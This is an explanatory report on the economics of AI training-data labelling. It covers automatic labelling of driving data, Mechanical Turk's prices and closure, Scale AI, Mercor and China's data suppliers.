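On driving data, replacing human labels with automatic ones reduces model performance slightly if the labelling software was trained on human labels from the same dataset, and substantially if it wasn't. A developer can probably drop three quarters or more of its human training labels with little harm, but dropping all of them still reduces performance substantially.

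### What people and models cost together

Savings measured in a working business are much smaller than 99.999%. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how TikTok labels videos that may break its content rules. Labelling by hand had cost the company tens of millions of dollars a month.

TikTok uses a model to estimate the probability that a video breaks a rule. If the probability is very high or very low, TikTok accepts the model's answer. Otherwise a person also labels the video, and a second person settles any disagreement. This reduced human work by 27% for sexually suggestive videos, 52% for clickbait and 85% for inappropriate promotions, with overall quality no lower than before. A label from a model on TikTok's own computers costs 6.8% as much as a human label, and the reported cost savings for the three categories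 are 25%, 48% and 79%, respectively.

These savings match the formula s × (1 − c), where s is the share of human work removed and c is the model's cost relative to a person's. The formula counts the model's cost only for videos it labels without a person. But the model has to process every video before its confidence is known, and including that cost lowers the saving to s − c, or about 20%, 45% and 78%. The difference matters more with a commercial model, which costs 0.34 to 0.51 times as much as a person. The paper reports a saving of 13% to 18% for sexually suggestive videos, but if TikTok paid for the model to process every video, labelling them would cost more than before.

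The saving could not exceed s even if computing were free. To save more, a company has to reduce the number of cases that people handle.

Having people check only the labels a model doubts may be harder for driving data than for TikTok, because TikTok needs one judgement per video and a busy street image needs about 30 boxes. If a model were confident about 95% of boxes, and the doubtful ones were spread at random, only about a fifth of such images would have no doubtful box. A person would have to open the other four fifths, but most of those would need only one or two boxes checked.

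### Driving models that need fewer boxes

Some developers avoid much of the labelling by changing what the model learns. A conventional driving system detects objects, predicts their movements and then plans a path, and the detection stage needs labelled boxes around objects for training. An end-to-end system learns to plan a path directly from sensor data. Its training target can be the path the human driver took, which the car has already recorded.

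Many end-to-end driving systems still use object labels for an extra training task. *GGDriver* (2026) cites one called iPad, which also learns to predict the movements of road users it might hit. Other systems avoid human labels by using the recording itself as the training target. *World4Drive* (2025) predicts a compressed version of what the cameras will record next, and training reduces the difference between that prediction and what they actually recorded.

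Self-driving planners trained without labels used to perform worse, but *S4-Driver* (2025) uses no human annotations and reports results that compare well with those of label-trained methods. According to *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026), a planner can do about as well without object labels if its training also draws on a suitable general-purpose image model.

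*DriveZero* (2026) also does without recorded human paths. Its planner learns from a second model that learned to drive by trial and error. The planner scored 94.8 on the NAVSIM benchmark, the same as the human driver, though a benchmark score is weak evidence of safety in real traffic.

These results threaten the bulk trade in boxes more than cheap labels do, because a developer that trains this way doesn't need most of the boxes. Some newer driving models instead need written labels, such as explanations of what the car should do and why, but software can produce those too. *SteerVLA* (2026) generates detailed descriptions of driving actions and the reasoning behind them without human supervision, whereas some earlier projects had people write or check such text.

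### Where people still label

Test sets are the clearest case for manual labelling. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) used a large model to label training images for a smaller one, but kept its manually labelled images only for the final test. If the large model had labelled the test images too, a motorcyclist that both models missed would not have counted as an error. Labelling with several models helps only a little, since Chen and colleagues at TikTok found that a second or third model often gave the same label as the first.

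End-to-end systems also need labelled test data, since a collision rate is of little use unless the tester knows where the other road users were. But test sets are much smaller than training sets. BDD has 70,000 training images and 10,000 validation images, so a developer that labelled only the validation images by hand would do about an eighth of the work of labelling both sets.

People also remain useful for labelling rare and dangerous scenes. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) recommends manual labels for these scenes and automatic or partly automatic labels for common ones, where approximate labels are enough. The missing riders and motorcycles in BDD show why, since both are uncommon in the data and a car that fails to detect them can kill someone.

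Safety evidence requires especially complete labels. Suppose a detector misses 2 of 100 labelled pedestrians, a failure rate of 2%. If the labels left out three more pedestrians and the detector missed them too, the true rate is 5 in 103, or nearly 5%. A vehicle whose position is measured, like the one in the drone study, can provide some evidence without an annotator, but passing pedestrians don't carry positioning equipment.

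### What remains to sell

Buyers have little reason to pay much more for a routine label than it would cost them to compute it. The automatic boxes in BDD cost less than a ten-thousandth of a cent each, compared with 3.6 cents for a human-drawn box. Adding automatic boxes to an archive therefore barely raises its price, because any buyer can run the same model on the raw images. Labels from a pipeline like Waymo's are harder to copy because they depend on many human labels.

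Automatic labelling can make unlabelled recordings more useful. Qi and colleagues tested a detector on a kind of driving data it had not been trained on, and it scored 59.4. The score rose to 64.2 when they added recordings of that kind, labelled by their pipeline, to the training data. The new recordings needed no hand labelling, but someone still had to make them. A fleet operator may have footage of unusual weather or near-collisions that a buyer can't generate from its own archive, though common motorway footage is unlikely to command the same premium.

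Automatic labelling does not necessarily reduce total spending on human labelling. If software cut the human share of the work to 15% but developers labelled ten times as much data, people would do 1.5 times as much work as before. More of that work would involve hidden objects, ambiguous rules and disputed cases, which require good judgement more than fast drawing. Annotation companies have already been moving towards expert work.

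## Crowd work: the open market for labelling tasks

From 2005 to 2026, developers could buy labels from strangers at a listed price on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where buyers posted small paid tasks and people around the world chose which ones to do. IEEE Spectrum traces it to a tool that Amazon built to divide up its own work, for jobs that people found easy but software could not do. According to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*, Amazon began promoting it in 2018 as a source of AI training labels through SageMaker, the machine-learning service of its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Ground Truth, the labelling part of SageMaker, supplied the drawing tools, sent out the images and collected the answers.

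Crowd work was the closest the trade came to an open market with posted prices. AWS's *Training data labeling using humans with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth* puts the workforce at more than 500,000 people, though that appears to count everyone who had signed up, and far fewer may have been active. Buyers did not have to negotiate a contract. They supplied their own images and paid for the labelling, so a fleet operator with recordings to sell had no use for this market.

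### How a buyer posted a task

A developer who wants boxes drawn around the cars in a set of street photographs can use Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth. WS-DL's *Using Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth for Crowdsourcing* (2025), a guide from a university research group, lists the steps. The developer puts the photographs in Amazon's online storage, picks a type of task, writes instructions and names the classes to label. The developer also chooses whether Mechanical Turk's crowd, its own staff or an outside vendor will do the work.

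For a crowd job, the developer chose a price per task from a drop-down list, as AWS's *Using the Amazon Mechanical Turk Workforce* explains. The developer also set a time limit for each worker, an expiry date for unclaimed tasks, and the number of people who would label each photograph. Each worker drew boxes on the photograph, and software merged their answers into one set of labels.

The bill had two parts. According to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI pricing*, the buyer paid a platform fee for each image, plus a labour charge for each worker who labelled it:

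cost per image = number of workers × price per task + platform fee

An older AWS post lists a cost of 8 cents an image for a job done by the buyer's own staff. AWS supplied no labour, so the 8 cents must be the platform fee.

Buyers who used Mechanical Turk without Ground Truth could also inspect the work and refuse to pay for it. They had 30 days to approve or reject a finished task before the system approved it automatically.

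### What the listed prices bought

AWS's *PublicWorkforceTaskPrice* lists the prices a buyer could offer. The table shows these prices and the cost of labelling 1,000 images at the lowest price, including a platform fee of 8 cents an image.

| Task | Price per worker | One worker | Three workers | Five workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a class for an image | $0.012 to $1.20 | $92 | $116 | $140 |
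| Draw boxes in an image | $0.036 to $1.20 | $116 | $188 | $260 |
| Segment an image | $0.84 to $1.20 | $920 | $2,600 | $4,280 |
| Label video frames | Not offered | – | – | – |
| Label a 3D point cloud | Not offered | – | – | – |

Some published price lists are wrong. *SageMaker Ground Truth* (2026), by Wring, a company that sells discounts on AWS services, gives Mechanical Turk prices of 3.6 cents for a video frame and 30 cents for a point cloud, but AWS did not let buyers use Mechanical Turk for either job. The list also gives 7 cents for segmenting an image, a twelfth of the lowest price AWS allowed.

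The best-known price, $0.036 a box, was actually the lowest price for a box-drawing task, which covered a whole image however many boxes it needed. At 7 seconds a box, it came to $18.50 an hour before fees only if each image needed a single box. Every price on the list is a whole number of cents multiplied by 1.2, which suggests that the prices included Mechanical Turk's usual 20% fee, although AWS describes the full amount as the worker's pay. Without the fee, the worker would get 3 cents a task, or about $15.40 an hour for single-box images. Time spent looking for tasks and reading instructions would lower the rate further.

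A street photograph with 30 objects takes 210 seconds at the same speed. At the lowest price, the worker would earn about 62 cents an hour, not much more than the Venezuelan worker who drew boxes for Mighty AI earned. To keep the worker's pay at $18.50 an hour, the buyer would have to offer $1.08 a photograph. AWS advised buyers to time a task first and offer more if it took longer, but the price list did not require them to.

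The $1.20 ceiling made detailed work hard to price fairly. At 3.6 cents a box, it covered 33 boxes, so workers earned less per hour on images with more objects. For segmentation at the speeds recorded for Cityscapes, $1.20 works out to less than 80 cents an hour for fine annotation and a little over $10 an hour for coarse annotation.

Asking several people to label each image multiplies the labour charge but not the platform fee. For simple image classification, five workers cost only about 50% more than one, because most of the bill is the fee. For boxes on busy streets, most of the bill is labour. If the developer submitted the 7,200 images from an hour of one camera's video as separate photographs, at $1.08 per worker per image, it would pay about $8,400 for one worker per image, $23,900 for three and $39,500 for five. Having a second person check the first one's boxes would cost less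 than having three people draw them, since even the thorough checking in *MUSES* only about doubled the work on an image.

The AWS tutorial *From Unlabeled Data to a Deployed Machine Learning Model* puts the cost of drawing boxes on 1,000 images at about $200, or 20 cents an image, which is more than five times the lowest price for one worker. It uses automatic labelling for the easiest images to reduce the cost.

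### Combining several answers

Wring gives three to five as the usual number of workers per image. The simplest way to combine their answers is a majority vote. If each worker is right with probability p, and they make mistakes independently, the probability that at least two of three are right is:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each worker is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time with three workers and 94.2% with five. The two extra workers raise accuracy by less than five percentage points but increase the labour charge by two thirds. AWS advised buyers that more workers could improve the labels in complex jobs but might make no difference in simple ones.

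A vote can also take account of each worker's record. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that starts from provisional answers, such as the majority's. It estimates how often each worker agrees with them, recalculates the answers with more weight on the reliable workers, and repeats both steps until the results settle. Suppose one worker who is right 95% of the time answers "yes" to a question, and two who are right 60% of the time answer "no". If both answers were equally likely at the start, the odds in favour of "yes" are:

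(0.95 ÷ 0.05) ÷ (0.60 ÷ 0.40)² = 19 ÷ 2.25 ≈ 8.4 to 1

A majority vote would choose "no", but "yes" is far more likely to be correct. The method needs enough answers from each worker to estimate their reliability, so it works poorly for someone who does only three tasks.

Boxes need another approach, because two people almost never draw the same rectangle. Software can match the boxes that overlap most and average their edges. If three workers place the left edge of a car at 100, 103 and 130 pixels, the average is 111. That is 11 and 8 pixels away from the two careful answers, and driving projects usually tolerate an error of only 2 to 4. The median, 103, would be safer.

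None of these methods works if the workers make the same mistake. If the instructions don't specify whether a parked bicycle counts, most workers may leave it out, and the vote will confirm the omission.

### Why the crowd suited driving data badly

Buyers had trouble getting consistent quality. A worker paid by the task earns more by working faster, and a buyer knows little about the person behind an account. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Important updates on MTurk marketplace integrity, Worker identity and Requester tools*, posted 15 years after the marketplace launched, described a programme of systems and staff to prevent fraud and abuse.

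Policing the work could hurt honest workers. The power to reject work protected buyers from bad labels, but it also let them refuse to pay for good ones. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026), a former full-time worker on the site and an organiser with the workers' group Turkopticon, describes buyers rejecting finished work in bulk, faulty algorithms suspending accounts, and security rules that could ban relatives for sharing an internet connection. She argues for better protection of workers and does not measure how common these problems were.

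Much driving footage was too confidential for crowd work. A crowd job on AWS failed unless the buyer declared that the data contained no information that could identify a person. Street video is full of faces and number plates, so a developer would have had to blur them first. The developer might also not want thousands of independent contractors to see recordings from an unreleased car. AWS directed buyers with confidential data to professional labelling companies that it had screened and that set their own prices.

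Buyers also could not use the crowd for the most expensive labels. AWS did not allow Mechanical Turk workers on video-frame or point-cloud jobs. It gave no reason in its instructions, but a likely one is the training required. A newcomer can draw a rectangle after reading a paragraph of instructions, but placing 3D boxes takes practice, and workers who pick up a task for a few cents have little reason to put in the time. A buyer could split a video into still images, but then no worker would follow a cyclist from one frame to the next.

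Language models created another problem, because workers could now have software do the task. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated how often this happened by repeating an earlier Mechanical Turk study. They asked workers to shorten the abstracts of medical papers and received 46 summaries from 44 people. To detect machine-written text, they trained a classifier on ChatGPT summaries and on summaries people had written for the earlier study, before ChatGPT existed. They also recorded keystrokes to see whether workers had typed or pasted their text. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

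The sample was small, and chatbots are good at summarising, so the result can't be applied directly to drawing boxes. The models available to workers have also improved greatly since 2023. But the study points to a serious problem for any buyer who relies on voting. If three workers paste the same question into the same chatbot, the buyer pays three times for one answer, which the chatbot would have given the buyer directly for much less. The workers' agreement also makes a wrong label look reliable.

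### The closure

Amazon closed Mechanical Turk in two steps. On 30 June 2026, it announced that the site would stop taking new customers on 30 July. The notice on the site read, "Existing users will not be impacted by this change." Less than four weeks after 30 July, Amazon announced in a new banner that the site would shut down on 30 September. Kauffman reports that only some users saw the banner, and that Amazon's email followed on 27 August.

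Mechanical Turk closed on schedule. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026), buyers had until 30 October to approve or reject the last finished tasks, and Amazon was to refund their unused balances by 30 November.

According to Amazon's notices, Ground Truth stopped accepting new customers on 30 July, but existing customers can still use it. AWS calls this stage "maintenance", in which it keeps a service running but adds no features. In July, The Decoder listed Ground Truth among the services closing to new customers, but SiliconANGLE's *Amazon’s Mechanical Turk service now on life support* (2026) presented it as the alternative that made Mechanical Turk unnecessary.

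Some of the confusion may come from Mechanical Turk's closure notice, which states that the closure "also applies to" Ground Truth. The next sentence explains that customers can no longer assign jobs to Mechanical Turk workers. They can still use their own staff or a vendor. As of mid-November, AWS's *Services in Sunset* did not list Ground Truth among the services with a set closing date. AWS did end a related service, Ground Truth Plus, on 30 June, as Classmethod's *Here is a summary of AWS service terminations and maintenance mode transitions* (2026) records. AWS had managed the labelling for customers of that service.

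Amazon gave no specific reason for closing Mechanical Turk. In a banner, it said only that it regularly reviews its services and had decided to close this one after an assessment. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* found no separate statement, and TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) reports that AWS did not explain the decision.

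The Decoder cites workers' use of language models and AI laboratories' preference for specialist firms such as Scale AI and Surge AI. Both explanations are plausible, but Amazon has confirmed neither. A broader cutback at AWS may also have contributed, since it moved about 20 services and features into maintenance on the same day in June. Amazon also gave up Ground Truth Plus, its managed labelling service, so it was not simply moving customers from the crowd to its own managed teams.

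## Annotation companies: from road scenes to expert work

Annotation companies take on labelling that was poorly suited to crowd workers. They recruit workers, teach them the customer's rules, build their tools, review their labels and commit to a result by contract. Buyers on Mechanical Turk had to do most of this themselves.

### What a company adds to the crowd

Scale AI began in 2016 with a service that looked much like crowd work. *Training Data For Self Driving Cars With Scale* (Wang, 2017) describes how the company labelled road scenes for one of the world's largest car makers. The customer's program sent Scale an image, a list of objects and a one-sentence instruction to draw a tight box around each car and pedestrian. Scale's workers drew the boxes, and its software returned them to the customer's server.

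The company did more than a crowd site would. Workers took online tests that measured their skill at each kind of task. For this customer, Scale changed the test to ensure that boxes were accurate to within one pixel, rather than the usual two to four. When the work went more slowly than expected, Scale found that workers were waiting for images to load and changed the tool to fetch the next image in advance. Wang, then the chief executive, writes that customers benefited through lower prices. The post is advertising and gives no figures, but it describes work the buyer no longer had to do.

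A contract with an annotation company covers matters that a crowdsourcing site leaves to the buyer, such as who may see confidential driving footage and who redoes faulty work.

A developer can also label data with its own staff, but skilled employees may resent the work. Meta assigned elite engineers to label data in its 6,500-person Applied AI unit. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit was in open revolt by June 2026 and that even Meta's chief technology officer called the reorganisation "atrocious".

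### How the company charges

Annotation companies charge by the task, by the hour or by the project. *Scale pivoted from AV to LLMs*, by the private-company research firm Sacra, describes Scale's early autonomous-vehicle business as charging per task, with labour and software bundled into the price.

A company that charges per task but pays its workers by the hour earns more when the work goes faster. Suppose it charges 4 cents a box and pays $5 an hour. At 7 seconds a box, labour costs about 1 cent, leaving 76% of the price for tools, review and profit. At the 14.5 seconds that Intel's team needed, labour costs 2 cents, leaving about half. The company therefore loses money when images load slowly, whereas on crowd sites the workers do, because they are paid per task.

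An hourly price moves that risk to the buyer. It suits work whose length nobody can predict, such as a doctor's correction of a model's diagnosis. If the doctor earns $100 an hour and the buyer pays $150, the mark-up is 50% of the doctor's pay. The gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for the work, is a third.

For a project, the buyer and supplier agree on a price for a finished set of tasks. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅 (Huxiu), explains that suppliers start from what an expert's time is worth and how much of it the work needs. Suppliers may also have to map out a workflow, write scoring criteria, check for errors and build software for the model to practise in.

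A buyer may refuse to pay the full amount for an order. According to 虎嗅's *Kimi实习生开公司，估值快200亿了* (2026), orders go through repeated acceptance checks, and buyers can cut or cancel an order if the data falls short. By then, the supplier may already have spent money on experts.

### Scale AI leaves the road

Scale's first boom depended on the research budgets of self-driving developers. Ford and Volkswagen then shut down Argo AI, Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, and Lyft sold its own to Toyota. The volume of labelling fell with each closure or sale. Sacra points out that task revenue drops faster than software subscription revenue, because customers stop paying when they stop sending images.

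Work on language models replaced the lost work. According to Sacra, Scale's business had moved by 2023 from labelling sensor data to managing human feedback for model developers. The title of an older Sacra report gives Scale's revenue as $290 million a year. Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus* estimates that annualised revenue had reached $1.5 billion by the end of 2024, about five times as much. Both figures come from an outside firm, and neither separates driving work from language work.

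Chirag Mahapatra, a vice-president at Scale's competitor Mercor, told 虎嗅 that typical jobs in the Mechanical Turk era were sorting spam and marking stop signs in driving images. Workers later chose the best of several answers from a model. Mercor then began hiring mathematics olympiad medallists and people with doctorates from Harvard and MIT to write out solutions and set grading criteria.

Scale has followed the same path. TBPN Digest (2025) summarises an interview in which Jason Droege, then Scale's interim chief executive, said that about 15% of the company's hundreds of thousands of contributors had doctorates and around 60% had at least a bachelor's degree. The other 40% or so had no bachelor's degree, so the company had kept a large general workforce.

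Expert labour raises the price of labelling. One start-up founder told Goldman in 2024 that data at "middle-school level" had once been good enough, but developers now needed experts. Another, whose company was training a model to advise carers of people with dementia, said its labelling costs had risen 40% in a year. He was trying to reduce them by using healthcare students and professors.

### What an expert task contains

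A label for a language model can be as simple as a choice between two answers. The expensive orders in 2026 are for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training favours the attempts that score well. 虎嗅 describes three parts to such an order: the task, a software environment for attempting it, and a way to score the attempt.

In one example, a manager writes that they want to go to Shanghai next week to see someone. The model has to search emails and a calendar to work out whom the manager means, find a free time and book the trip. The supplier therefore builds a mock company with its own email, calendar and booking system. These systems must update when the model sends a message, then return to their starting state before the next attempt.

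A program can check whether the model sent an email, but the email may have gone to the wrong person or lacked an attachment. Experts therefore break a good result down into separate scoring criteria. Some tasks have 40 or 50 criteria and a few have more than a hundred, and the price rises with the number of criteria.

Expert work is also harder to check than a bounding box. A reviewer can compare a box with the image in seconds, but only another lawyer would notice that a lawyer's scoring rule for contracts rewards the wrong clause.

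### Meta buys half of Scale

In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, valuing the company at about $29 billion. Wang left to run Meta's AI work. Within days, OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out its work with Scale. Google also pulled back. Sacra estimated that Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025, which would have been about 13% of Scale's estimated annualised revenue.

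Meta's purchase was only one reason for these losses. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Scale supplied a small fraction of OpenAI's data, and that OpenAI was already winding down the relationship before the deal and wanted more specialised data from other providers.

About a month after the deal, Scale cut 14% of its workforce, which had numbered 1,400 according to The American Bazaar. In a memo that GovTech quotes, Droege blamed overexpansion in generative AI and "too many layers" of management. He merged 16 groups into five teams, one of them for experts. The memo is weak evidence that the loss of customers didn't contribute to the cuts, because a chief executive has reasons not to blame a new shareholder.

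Scale has since focused more on building AI applications for companies and governments. In July 2026, it hired Francis deSouza, formerly chief operating officer of Google Cloud, as chief executive. *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026) reports that the applications business was on course to overtake the data business within 18 months. DeSouza told Axios that he expected the need for data labelling to keep growing (*Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO*, 2026).

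In early December 2026, Scale cut dozens of jobs from the team that supplies the leading AI laboratories, citing customers' changing needs. 유 (2026), in *알렉산드르 왕 메타행 이후 계속되는 후폭풍…스케일AI, SW 엔지니어 추가 감원*, describes the cuts as another consequence of the Meta deal, after which competing technology companies reduced their work with Scale.

Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, puts Scale's full-time staff at roughly 1,300 in mid-2026 and its revenue target for the year at more than $1 billion. Droege gave a staff figure of about 1,100 in September 2025, so the company had been hiring again before the latest cuts. The revenue target is lower than Sacra's estimate for the end of 2024. If both revenue figures are about right, Scale may have shrunk while its competitors grew quickly.

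### Why buyers want a neutral supplier

An order for training data reveals what the customer is working on. A car developer that orders thousands of labelled scenes of cyclists at night shows its supplier where its detector fails. A language-model developer reveals more. Sacra lists unreleased model outputs, safety data, scoring criteria and product plans among what customers hand over. Scale makes the same point in its publicity. Fenkell (2026), in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, writes that training data carries "the priorities of the labs that commissioned it".

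A supplier whose main shareholder competes with its customers could pass such information to that shareholder or serve it first. Scale could lose business even if it did neither, because customers can't easily see what happens inside a supplier and can move sensitive work to a company that doesn't raise these doubts.

Buyers had accepted smaller conflicts of interest before. Fortune (2025) lists Amazon, Nvidia and Meta itself among Scale's earlier investors, and Google and OpenAI still bought from Scale. After the deal, their competitor Meta owned nearly half of Scale, and Scale's founder, who knew its customers' projects, was running Meta's AI work. Buyers seem to have objected to that degree of control.

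Neutrality between countries has also become a selling point. Fenkell writes that Scale has long refused to sell data to Chinese AI laboratories and has lost revenue as a result. Scale sells to the US military, so it has a commercial interest in presenting sales to Chinese laboratories as a security risk. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and hopes to win Chinese model developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

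### Mercor's accounts

Mercor started in 2023 as a recruitment tool and now finds lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers to train and test AI models. Its finances are unusually well documented for a private company because The Information obtained a financial document and published the figures in July 2026. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) gives the main figures. The table converts the percentages to approximate amounts.

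| Mercor, first half of 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $614 million |
| From model developers (about 91%) | $559 million |
| From all other customers | $55 million |
| Pay for contractors (about two thirds of revenue) | $409 million |
| Left after contractors' pay | $205 million |

The gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, so customers went from paying about $137 for every $100 of direct cost to about $149. That margin has to cover salaries, offices and computing, so the profit margin is lower.

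Mercor's headline revenue can mislead in two ways. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, notes that the company reports revenue gross, so the total includes money it passes on to contractors. The $2 billion in annualised revenue that Mercor reported for June is also one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, and the company had not earned that much in any year. The figure implies revenue of about $167 million for June, but the business was growing fast, and the average month in the first half brought in about $102 million.

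Mercor depends on a few large customers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and any of them could build its own network of experts or switch to a competitor. Mercor pays contractors by the job, which limits its own loss when a customer leaves. If it lost a customer that spends $100 million a year, its gross profit would fall by about $33 million, and its contractors would lose most of the other $67 million.

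In March 2026, attackers reached Mercor through a product or service in its software supply chain. 虎嗅 reports a four-terabyte data leak and a class action. Meta, a large customer, paused its work with Mercor and had not resumed it by July. Mercor had no competitor as its main shareholder, but that independence alone did not keep customers' secrets safe.

Investors still backed Mercor after the breach. On 10 November 2026, the company announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its value a year earlier. The valuation is 10 times Mercor's annualised revenue for June, or about 30 times what was left of that revenue after paying contractors. Riley (2026) notes in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* that Mercor named no lead investor. Some of the money went to employees for their shares, and the company has not disclosed how much was left for the business.

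*Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), which announced the funding, presents ordinary companies as Mercor's next customers. They would pay Mercor to test AI agents on their own work and then train models to do it better. In its fundraising forecasts, Mercor expects model developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, with a gross margin of 56%. A company raising money has a strong incentive to make such forecasts, and Mercor's first-half figures were still far from them.

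Other suppliers have grown without Meta's money or Mercor's publicity. Surge AI, a competitor that also organises experts, had revenue of about $1.2 billion in 2024, and its founder said that it had made a profit almost from the first day. AfterQuery's valuation rose from $300 million in April 2026 to a reported $3.2 billion in September, according to 钛媒体's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*

### China's data firms and their prices

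The boom reached China six months to a year later. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, used to rely on its own traffic and labelling teams, but 虎嗅's *中国AI最有权力的数据掌舵人* (2026) reports that it had begun buying from outside on a large scale over the previous year and a half. In September 2026, the data firm UniPat, then less than a year old, was reportedly about to raise $300 million at a $2.5 billion valuation in a round led by Alibaba.

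Anonymous industry insiders told 虎嗅 that sellers quote 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a user's behaviour in an application. A recording of every step in a complete piece of work can cost about 10,000 yuan, or nearly $1,500. Buying 10,000 of the cheaper records would cost 10 million to 30 million yuan. These are asking prices, and a large buyer may well pay less.

The price of a work recording looks less extraordinary when compared with the cost of expert time. Part-time experts in China earn 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour, and data firms there pay 60% to 70% of their revenue to labellers. At those hourly rates, the labellers' share of 10,000 yuan pays for 6 to 14 hours of an expert's work.

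Buyers complain that much of their money never reaches an expert. 虎嗅's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) follows an order from a Beijing model developer for 100,000 questions and answers on law, medicine and programming. The developer budgeted 5 million yuan, and the contractors subcontracted the work.

| Stage of the order | Yuan per item |
|---|---|
| The developer pays the first contractor | 50 |
| The first contractor pays a second, at a regional data centre | 30 |
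| The second contractor pays campus agents | 12 to 15 |
| The agents pay students | 1.5 to 3 |

The students received 3% to 6% of the price, while Mercor pays its contractors two thirds. Someone earning 1.5 yuan for a medical question can't spend long on it.

Weak inspection made the problem worse. Developers usually checked only 3% to 5% of a delivery, so suppliers prepared the first 5% carefully and filled the rest with machine-generated answers. This works only if the buyer checks the start of the batch, because a random sample of 20 items would contain an average of 19 from the filler. Even with random checks, a reviewer without legal or medical training may not recognise a plausible machine-written answer as wrong.

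Some buyers have therefore begun to test data by its effect on a model. They train one version with a supplier's data and one without, compare the scores, and blacklist suppliers whose data doesn't help. The test takes computing time, and buyers can't run it until they have the data. The result also depends on the model, so a batch that helps one developer's model may not help another's.

Personal contacts matter a great deal when quality is so hard to establish. Several people in the trade told 虎嗅 that a data firm's real advantage was knowing whoever controls the budget at a large developer. Suppliers who hear early what a laboratory wants next can find experts and prepare samples two weeks before anyone else. Some suppliers have reportedly promised shares to people who influence purchases. Much of this evidence is anonymous, so it shows how the abuses work but not how common they are.

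Budgets may not support the valuations yet. 虎嗅 puts Chinese spending on advanced training data at no more than about 2 billion yuan. UniPat's reported valuation is about 17 billion yuan, more than eight times as much, so its investors are counting on a large increase in spending.

### A market in data or in managed labour?

Mercor spends about two thirds of its revenue on contractors, and Chinese firms spend a similar share on labellers. Suppliers base their prices on expert hours, much as law firms do, and they have to keep producing new material. According to 虎嗅, a developer that buys 100,000 items may rework them into 300,000, so the supplier can't sell that developer the same material twice. After finishing one branch of law, for example, the supplier has to move on to another.

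The case for a market in data is that the same work can be sold to several customers. Mahapatra said that a laboratory may help design a dataset and keep it for itself, but that other datasets can be sold to several buyers, who together pay for the experts' time. Snorkel AI has moved in this direction, from selling labelling tools to selling datasets that are ready for training. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026) reports that Snorkel's revenue grew 18-fold and its valuation tripled in a year, to more than $3.5 billion. But the article also describes Snorkel building a dedicated dataset from experts' rules and a few real samples, so a "ready-made" dataset may not have existed before the customer asked for it.

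Gross margins offer a rough test. If producing a dataset costs a share c of what one buyer pays, and n buyers each pay the same price, then:

gross margin = 1 − c/n

If c is two thirds, the margin is 33% when a dataset has one buyer, 67% when it has two and 78% when it has three. Mercor's 33% is what a company would earn if it sold nearly every dataset once. Mercor's forecast of 56% for 2030 corresponds to an average of one and a half buyers per dataset.

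The test has limits. Buyers pay less for data that their competitors can also buy, and if two buyers each paid half the exclusive price, the margin would stay at 33%. Margins can also rise for other reasons, such as software that does part of the experts' work. Even so, a company that regularly resold its data at full price would not need to spend two thirds of its revenue on new labour.

In July 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications in which AI agents can practise. These practice environments could change suppliers' costs, because a supplier pays for a mock accounting system once and can use it for many customers, although each may still want its own tasks and scoring rules.

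Records of user behaviour are the clearest case of buyers paying for data rather than for labelling, because the records already exist. The founder of one profitable Chinese AI application told 虎嗅 that he had asked a friend at the model developer DeepSeek where the technology was heading. The friend suggested that he stop making products and sell his data, and he found the prices on offer tempting. His users had created the records while using the application, so the price depended on their value to a model developer and hardly at all on hours of labelling.

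## Why a finished dataset is hard to sell

Annotation companies still earn most of their money from making new data to order, even though selling a finished dataset many times ought to be more profitable. Part of the explanation comes from older economics papers about inventions and second-hand cars.

### Inspecting the data

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, pointed out that buyers don't know what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they have got it for free. The seller also risks the first buyer copying the information at almost no cost and reselling it.

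Arrow noted that the paradox would disappear if sellers could fully control how others use their information. He doubted that the law could achieve this, since using information reveals some of it. A car maker that looked through a seller's scenes and then declined to buy them could still film the same kind of junction in fog. If the car maker had kept copies, the seller would find it hard to prove that they had been used to train a detector.

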